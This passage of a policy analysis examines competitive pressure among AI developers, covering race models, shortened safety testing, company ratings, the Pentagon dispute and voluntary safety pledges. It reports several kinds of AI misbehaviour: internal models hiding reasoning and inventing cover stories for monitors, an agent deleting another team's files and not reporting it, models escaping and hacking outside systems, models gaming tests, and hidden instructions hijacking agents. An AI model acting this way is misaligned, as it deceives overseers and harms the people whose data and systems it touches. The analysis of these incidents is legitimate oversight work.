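Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information from the 2013 model. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival notices. The two results are compatible, because teams that choose only once can learn from each other only that the race is close, while teams that can respond can also catch cheating early. Real developers respond to each other constantly, so the newer result is probably the better guide. It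 counts against a suggestion by Armstrong and colleagues that teams should sometimes keep what they know secret.

### An example with two developers

Suppose two equally good developers each choose whether to spend fully on safety or cut that spending. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts, it wins 80 percent of the time. A winner that spent fully never causes a disaster, but a winner that cut causes one 20 percent of the time. Each developer values winning without a disaster at 100, its rival winning without one at 20, and a disaster at 0.

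If both are careful, each can expect

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

If one cuts alone, it wins 80 percent of the time and avoids disaster in 80 percent of those wins, so it can expect

0.8 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 68

Its careful rival can expect only

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 32.8

If both cut, the odds are even again but a fifth of the wins end in disaster, and each can expect

0.5 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 48

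A developer does better by cutting safety spending whatever its rival does. It gets 68 instead of 60 if the rival doesn't cut, and 48 instead of 32.8 if the rival does. So both cut, and each ends up with 48 when it could have had 60. They also raise the chance of disaster from zero to 20 percent, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

Now suppose a rival's safe win is worth 60 instead of 20, perhaps because the developers own shares in each other or have agreed to split very large profits.

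| This developer | Its rival | Payoff if a rival's safe win is worth 20 | Payoff if it is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 80 |
| Cuts | Careful | 68 | 76 |
| Careful | Cuts | 32.8 | 58.4 |
| Cuts | Cuts | 48 | 64 |

A developer with a careful rival now does better by being careful too: it gets 80, compared with 76 for cutting safety. Care becomes the better response to a careful rival once a rival's win is worth about 47 to the developer. But both cutting safety is also stable, because a developer that reformed alone would drop from 64 to 58.4. A developer would choose care whatever its rival did only if a rival's win were worth more than about 83.

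So sharing gains can reduce racing, even if the gains go to the public rather than to rivals. Suppose the winner must give most of its gains to the public, so that winning is worth only 40 to a developer, while a rival's win is still worth 20. Two careful developers would each expect 30. If only one cut safety spending, it would expect 29.6. OpenAI's old cap on shareholders' returns could in principle have worked this way, although a cap on one company doesn't reduce what its rivals would gain by winning.

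### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, meaning that each does its share of the work while still competing on everything else. It helps if companies trust each other to cooperate (high trust), gain a lot when everyone does (shared upside), and lose little if a rival cheats (low exposure). It also helps if a company gains little by cheating (low advantage) and if everyone suffers when everyone cheats (shared downside).

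Raising the value of a rival's win from 20 to 60 improves three of these. Two careful developers now get 80 each instead of 60. A careful developer whose rival cuts safety gets 58.4 instead of 32.8. A developer that cuts safety while its rival is careful used to gain 8 points by doing so and now loses 4. The shared downside gets weaker, though, because two developers that both cut safety now get 64 each instead of 48.

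Trust then decides which outcome they get. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, a developer should be careful when

80p + 58.4(1 − p) > 76p + 64(1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 58 percent. With the original numbers no amount of trust would be enough, since cutting paid even against a rival that was certain to be careful. Trust also feeds on itself. A company that sees its rival become more suspicious has grounds to become more suspicious in turn, and Askell and colleagues expect this to be worse when the leaders are close together.

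Outsiders can change the payoffs too. With a rival's win still worth only 20, a penalty of 10 for cutting safety would reduce the lone cutter's payoff from 68 to 58, less than the 60 from mutual care, so care would become stable. Making developers bear more of the harm they cause would also work. The example assumes, unrealistically, that a developer loses only its share of the gains in a disaster. If each developer counted a disaster as −100, cutting alone would be worth 52, which is also less than 60.

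Real companies have more than two options, since they can be somewhat careful. A company can also underinvest in safety without ever deciding to, because nobody there foresaw the consequences, and rivals may disagree about whether someone has cheated. On the other hand, companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate. Askell and colleagues therefore think one-shot examples like this one are more likely to make people too pessimistic than too optimistic.

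### How much racing might cost

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate the danger of this competition. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. They pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, set at the level that is best for the three companies as a group, it lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent.

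The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the model until racing companies chose that speed, so these figures should not be quoted as forecasts. The model offers two reasons why companies would go so fast. Each company wants the commercial prize, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because its two rivals bear the rest. Removing competition for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

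In this model, raising safety budgets helps less than slowing down. The racing companies devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety, and making all of them devote 25 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent. Slowing down helps more because safety knowledge has longer to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan leaves out both the harm to outsiders and the benefits that customers would have to wait for, so 69 months isn't the right pace for society, even if every other number is correct.

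People seem to behave roughly as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players adjusted to their opponents' latest choices. This resembles the version of the 2013 model in which teams know only their own capability and weak teams take more risks. But the players weren't responsible for a company and had no safety team to challenge their choices.

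### From six months of testing to a few days

Testing time is the most measurable sign of haste. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, but testers had only days with the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The many outlets that carried the story were all repeating the Financial Times report, so their coverage counts as one piece of evidence.

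OpenAI describes its work with outside testers more favorably. It says it gave them early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards so they could see the underlying capabilities, and let several organizations read a model's written reasoning. The two accounts could both be accurate, because a tester can have excellent access for only four days. A shorter test also isn't always worse, since automated tests can do in an afternoon what used to take people weeks. But the Financial Times' sources said that the testing had become less thorough as well as shorter. The race model would predict this change as rivals caught up with OpenAI, though a comparison of two AI models is weak evidence of a trend.

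### Warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* described emails that two employees had sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

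*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts on security flaws as soon as outside researchers report them. The researchers said OpenAI had at first dismissed them. Pusateri also conceded that OpenAI needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. The company had by then delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 model, which a developer that cared only about speed would not have done.

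The emails are stronger evidence than the testers' complaints because reporters read them. They establish that the warning came before the attack, but not that better monitoring would have stopped it or that competition was to blame. The executives' reply, as reported, was about a schedule, and a company without rivals can also be in a hurry because it has bills to pay and has promised customers a launch date.

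The people quoted in the report disagree about the cause. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, thought OpenAI had cared more about beating competitors than protecting its own systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longtime critic who runs the AI Futures Project, partly blamed OpenAI's poor security and sloppy training, but added that the other companies weren't much better. Anthropic, Google and Meta compete in the same market, yet according to 杨, OpenAI had the most incidents of worrying behavior by its models. So either competition isn't the whole explanation, or OpenAI found and disclosed more of what went wrong.

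A few days later David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned publicly. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). A broken culture is a different problem from competitive pressure, although competition could contribute to it.

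At about the same time, a departing Anthropic researcher said that the contest for technological leadership was overriding safety at Anthropic and its competitors, according to a Chinese report, 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). This is the most direct testimony for the race explanation, and it comes from a company whose founders meant it to be the careful one. It is still one person's judgement about other people's motives. Leaks are also a poor way to rank companies, because contented employees seldom resign publicly or give their emails to reporters, and a company whose staff keep quiet may look safer than it is.

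### Models that staff don't want to release

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

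Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but we can't infer from it what share of the staff agree. The fear is also about the future, since the companies had not released the models in question. Judging by this report, they were so far doing what the worried employees wanted.

Holding back a release doesn't end the race, however, because a developer can use the unreleased model to speed up its own research and keep pulling ahead. Staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Restricting them this way would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from another escape like the one that hit Hugging Face.

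OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had accepted delays in the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the first version of the two-developer example, a company that slows down alone can expect to lose. Anthropic, which now has public shareholders to answer to, did so anyway, so either it wants something besides winning or it thought the delay would barely affect its chances. It would be easier to tell which if Anthropic had said how long the delay lasted.

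## When safety pays: staff, customers and reputation

Anthropic may also have expected to benefit from its delay. A reputation for caution might help a company hire good researchers and win over nervous customers. Its rivals would then have a selfish reason to be cautious too, and Amodei's race to the top depends on that incentive.

### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei's account centers on hiring. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. The process goes roughly like this:

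1. Anthropic adopts X, accepts the cost, and publishes what it is doing.
2. Some researchers whom every company wants choose Anthropic because of X.
3. They tell the other companies why.
4. After hearing this a few times, the other companies adopt X so that they stop losing people.
5. X is now normal, and Anthropic needs a new practice if it wants to stand out.

Most businesses would hate the fourth step, but Anthropic wants rivals to copy it. Amodei thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it.

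He doesn't say what X was in any actual case, or name any company that copied it. He reports only that companies became "much more interested", which doesn't mean they adopted anything. A company that wants to reassure recruits could also copy the announcement without carrying out the expensive part.

The process also needs recruits who care about safety as well as money. In 2025, when Meta was offering some researchers $100 million, Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic than other companies, and that some wouldn't talk to Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2025). But Anthropic was then worth $61.5 billion, and by about June 2026 investors valued it at roughly $965 billion, according to Particle News, so anyone who stayed on principle also made a very good investment. Eastern Eye reports that Amodei worries some newer recruits are coming for the money. As Anthropic gets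 richer, its success at hiring becomes weaker evidence about its safety practices.

Amodei admits a tension between leading the field and not speeding it up, which arises because the leader has the most influence. He adds that a company in second or third place still has some influence, and that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Its willingness to do so seems to have limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. By his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and it won't limit the pace of its research alone.

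### Did the market spread safety policies?

The best test of the idea is the frontier safety framework. In this published policy, a company states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, hoping others would follow, as Amodei explained in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). OpenAI published one that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025.

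Governments were also pushing in this direction, so it may not have been purely a race to the top. The British government asked developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta and xAI produced theirs that month. The five American companies later published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies.

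The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, had not published a full framework by mid-2026. Mistral hadn't done so even though it is French and has to follow EU rules, so government pressure doesn't explain everything either. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic set the example, OpenAI copied it partly by choice, and governments pushed the slower companies to follow. Nobody has properly separated the effects of imitation and government pressure, and the two may have worked together, since a government can more easily demand something that one company already does.

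Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some of them now make pausing depend on what competitors do.

### Do business customers pay for reliability?

Anthropic is the obvious company to check because it has the strongest reputation for safety and sells mostly to businesses. Businesses supply about 80 percent of its revenue, and more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026). PitchBook also estimates that a group of customers who spent $100 in one year would spend at least $140 in the next. Particle News put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion by about June 2026, up from roughly $14 billion in February.

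So a company can have a reputation for safety and still make enormous sales. But Anthropic also had some of the most capable models, and its customers may have cared only about that. Sales figures can't show how much those customers value reliability, because that would require comparing two models with the same capability and price.

There is still good reason to expect businesses to pay for some kinds of safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Any company would choose an agent that doesn't do this if it could tell beforehand which agents do.

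### Two public ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to help by grading companies. For its July 2026 Index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the results. Gray Swan, a security startup, tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 tests, including one of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times.

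| Company | Safety Index grade (score out of 4.3) | Cheating rate of a recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Meta got a D+ on the Index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ in the part of the Index on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

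The Index relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose, so its grades can be too low for companies that disclose little and too high for those that disclose a lot. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A careful company could reasonably reject that statement. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

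Gray Swan's results are closer to what a buyer needs, but they are imprecise. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was also 4.1 percent, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan may also have a conflict of interest, because it sells private tests to developers and its cofounder, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee of OpenAI, whose models took the first four places. But it pays for the public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts and publishes its data, so outsiders can at least check its work.

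Choosing a model by company alone could be a serious mistake. Google came third on the Index, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, the worst result of the 20 models tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different test, which measured whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an agent.

It is hard to find a company that changed course because of a rating. Gray Swan's tracker is only days old. Meta is the best candidate on the Index. It failed in the first edition, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and rose from sixth to fourth place in the latest one. But it improved partly by publishing a more detailed safety framework, which it had promised governments and which new laws were about to require. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, didn't return the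 survey.

Companies don't visibly respond to most specific warnings either. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk that outside evaluators had published since March 2023. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, the company had not both publicly documented a specific fix and credited the finding. This is a demanding standard, and companies may have fixed some of the problems quietly, but that doesn't help a customer choose between models. If companies don't publicly answer a detailed report of a flaw, they probably won't publicly answer a grade of C+ either.

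### What it cost to refuse the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a rare case of a company refusing to drop a limit when a large customer told it to. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate basic rights.

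In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Fortune, 2026).

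Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the judges would probably grant it.

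The contract was small. Even if the Pentagon had paid all $200 million in one year, that would have been about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the $47 billion annual rate. The indirect damage was larger. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, although it is suing and so has an incentive to give a high figure. In its prospectus, the company warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

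But Anthropic gained ChatGPT users who left over OpenAI's own contract with the department, though we have no good figure for how many. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first months of the dispute. Businesses had plenty of other reasons to buy Claude, so that growth shouldn't be credited to the refusal, but it does show that Anthropic could afford to refuse. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived doing so.

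The Pentagon found other suppliers within months, whereas a successful race to the top would have put pressure on other developers to refuse as well. The Future of Life Institute says that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all went from banning military uses to seeking defense work. Its reviewers also criticized Anthropic's remaining military engagements, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how Claude had been used, but that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic suffered real consequences for keeping its limits, though they were narrow.

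The Pentagon also saw those limits as a defect in the product. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Customers can punish a safety practice as well as reward it, and the Pentagon could also discourage other customers.

### Risks that customers don't notice

Customers tend to reward a developer for preventing harms that affect them, such as deleted files, leaked data and wrong answers. They have much less reason to care about harms to strangers. In Gray Swan's tests, 2.9 percent of attempts to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. An accounting firm that uses the model to check invoices is no worse off because of this weakness. A drug company might prefer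 weaker safeguards if strong ones kept blocking its legitimate questions.

Markets handle rare disasters even worse. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. It is worth $10 billion to the world, so someone should buy it. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so the safeguard is worth at most $1 billion to its shareholders. If the developer buys it anyway, its customers will see no difference, because a rival without the safeguard will look just as safe in almost every year.

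Insurers often help with this sort of problem by charging careless companies more. But Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Employees are the most likely exception. A researcher can refuse to work for a reckless company even if its customers are happy, and many researchers worry about catastrophe. So Amodei's story about recruits is more promising than any story about customers. But recruits have to judge a company before they join, largely from what it publishes, and the people who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack already worked there.

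## Pledges and company safety policies, and whether they were kept

Much of what a recruit can read about a developer's safety work consists of promises. Companies make some of them jointly, usually at a summit or the White House, in documents of a few pages. They make others individually, in safety frameworks that can run to twenty pages. Companies promise much more in these frameworks than in joint pledges, but each company can change its own framework.

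### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies undertook to:

1. attack their own models to look for dangers, and have outsiders do the same ("red-teaming")
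2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves, including dishonest employees
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognize AI-generated sound and images
6. publish what their models can and can't do, along with the results of safety tests
7. do research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
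8. build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

The eighth is the only one mainly about benefits. It concerns what the technology is for and doesn't mention who gets the profits.

Where these promises mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than the best one the company already has, so a company could release a slightly weaker model untested and still keep its word. The first version, signed in July, promised even less. As Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), it covered only models more powerful than any already on the market.

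The companies also intended the promises to lapse once regulations on the same issues took effect. Until then, nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them, and a company that broke a promise faced no penalty.

### Grading the 16 companies

Wang and colleagues checked the eight promises themselves, using 30 yes-or-no questions. They split the promise about model weights into three questions: does the company describe how it secures the weights, does it have a program for detecting insider threats, and does it limit access to staff who need it?

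A company got a point on a question only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent. This is weaker agreement than it may seem, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Many questions required judgement, so small differences between companies mean little. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Anthropic second with 80, a gap of one question out of 30.

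The average was 53 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. These are the results for the four frontier developers that signed (xAI was not among the signatories):

| Promise | Average of all 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling AI-made sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Publishing abilities, limits and test results | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
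| Research on harms to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| All 30 questions | 53% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% |

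The high average for labeling is inflated because companies that don't make sound or images had nothing to label and received full marks. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84 percent, still the best result for any promise.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues put the average at 17 percent in their abstract and 23 percent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among eleven companies with no points but give all three points in their detailed scores. At least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. This is worrying because anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the safeguards that run on the developer's servers.

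Silence is also easiest to excuse on this promise, because publishing details of security measures could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that for each of the three points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could have too. Meta's score of zero is less alarming than it looks, because Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

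### What the grades can't tell us

A low grade means that a company hasn't publicly documented its work, which doesn't prove that it broke a promise. Only the sixth promise required the companies to publish anything. Anthropic's zero on the promise to help address society's greatest challenges is surprising, since its chief executive writes at length about curing disease. The score may reflect what Anthropic had documented by 2024 more than what it was doing.

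The scoring could also be generous. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety because they had all joined the same government consortium. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step when the company was doing something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

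The grades also don't show whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported what its models can do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other signatories. The members may have taken the promises more seriously, but they were also the biggest developers, with the most staff to write documents, while some of the other signatories barely train models.

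The journalist Melissa Heikkilä had reached similar conclusions in 2024 by asking the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and she found more progress on red-teaming and labeling than on sharing information.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define exactly what counts as keeping them, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public progress reports. The White House had a chance to follow this advice less than two years after the study's cutoff date.

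### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which models from several developers had broken into outside systems, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord's text is one page long.

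Each company is supposed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).
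2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the other layers.

This is a sensible design. The second and fourth layers are meant to catch failures like the one before the Hugging Face attack, when managers at OpenAI missed the significance of what another team had noticed.

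The accord is more specific than the 2023 promises, and it adds an outside check. But each company picks its own auditor, the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes making the findings public. Anyone grading the companies on this pledge would face the same problem as Wang and colleagues. The accord's commitments are also the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for companies that train frontier models.

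The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord's text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

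The people involved already disagree about what they signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as done, with the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks is right, the accord takes the place of a law. In his November essay, Amodei also counted the accord as support for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. That reading is generous, because a company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits once a year.

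### Seoul, and a promise to stop

Sixteen companies made a joint pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

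Taken literally, this is a promise to stop, which is much stronger than anything in the White House promises. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the document says their approaches "may evolve in the future". The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the pledge, except where doing so would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that testing is meaningless unless someone can block a release. They pointed to the drug industry, where the regulator decides whether a company may sell a product.

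One easily checked part of the pledge was a promise to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) both signed but broke this promise, as neither had published a full framework by mid-2026.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organized by China's AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close ties to the government. They promised to red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and support safety research. These commitments are much closer to the White House list than to the Seoul pledge, and are also voluntary.

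### How a framework works

The Seoul pledge depends on the frameworks because they contain the thresholds. A framework names a dangerous ability. The company tests for it and adds safeguards if a model has it, and then somebody decides whether to go ahead. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, shows how this works for biological weapons.

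Anthropic first asks whether a model has reached a capability threshold, meaning that it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

Safety tests have to bring out the best a model can do, because a determined criminal will try hard to do the same. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or giving it several tries and keeping the best one. If a model does poorly only because the test was weak, its developer may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

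A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. Anthropic uses separate AI programs to screen requests and answers, vets users who need exemptions, pays people to find ways around the screening, and tightens security for the model's weights.

Finally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. They usually decide before informing the people who oversee them, who sit on the board and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board.

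The testing step is getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out that its models had reached one of its thresholds was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass the testing step and make the other two steps useless.

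### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research.

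Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace would mean achieving that gain in one year.

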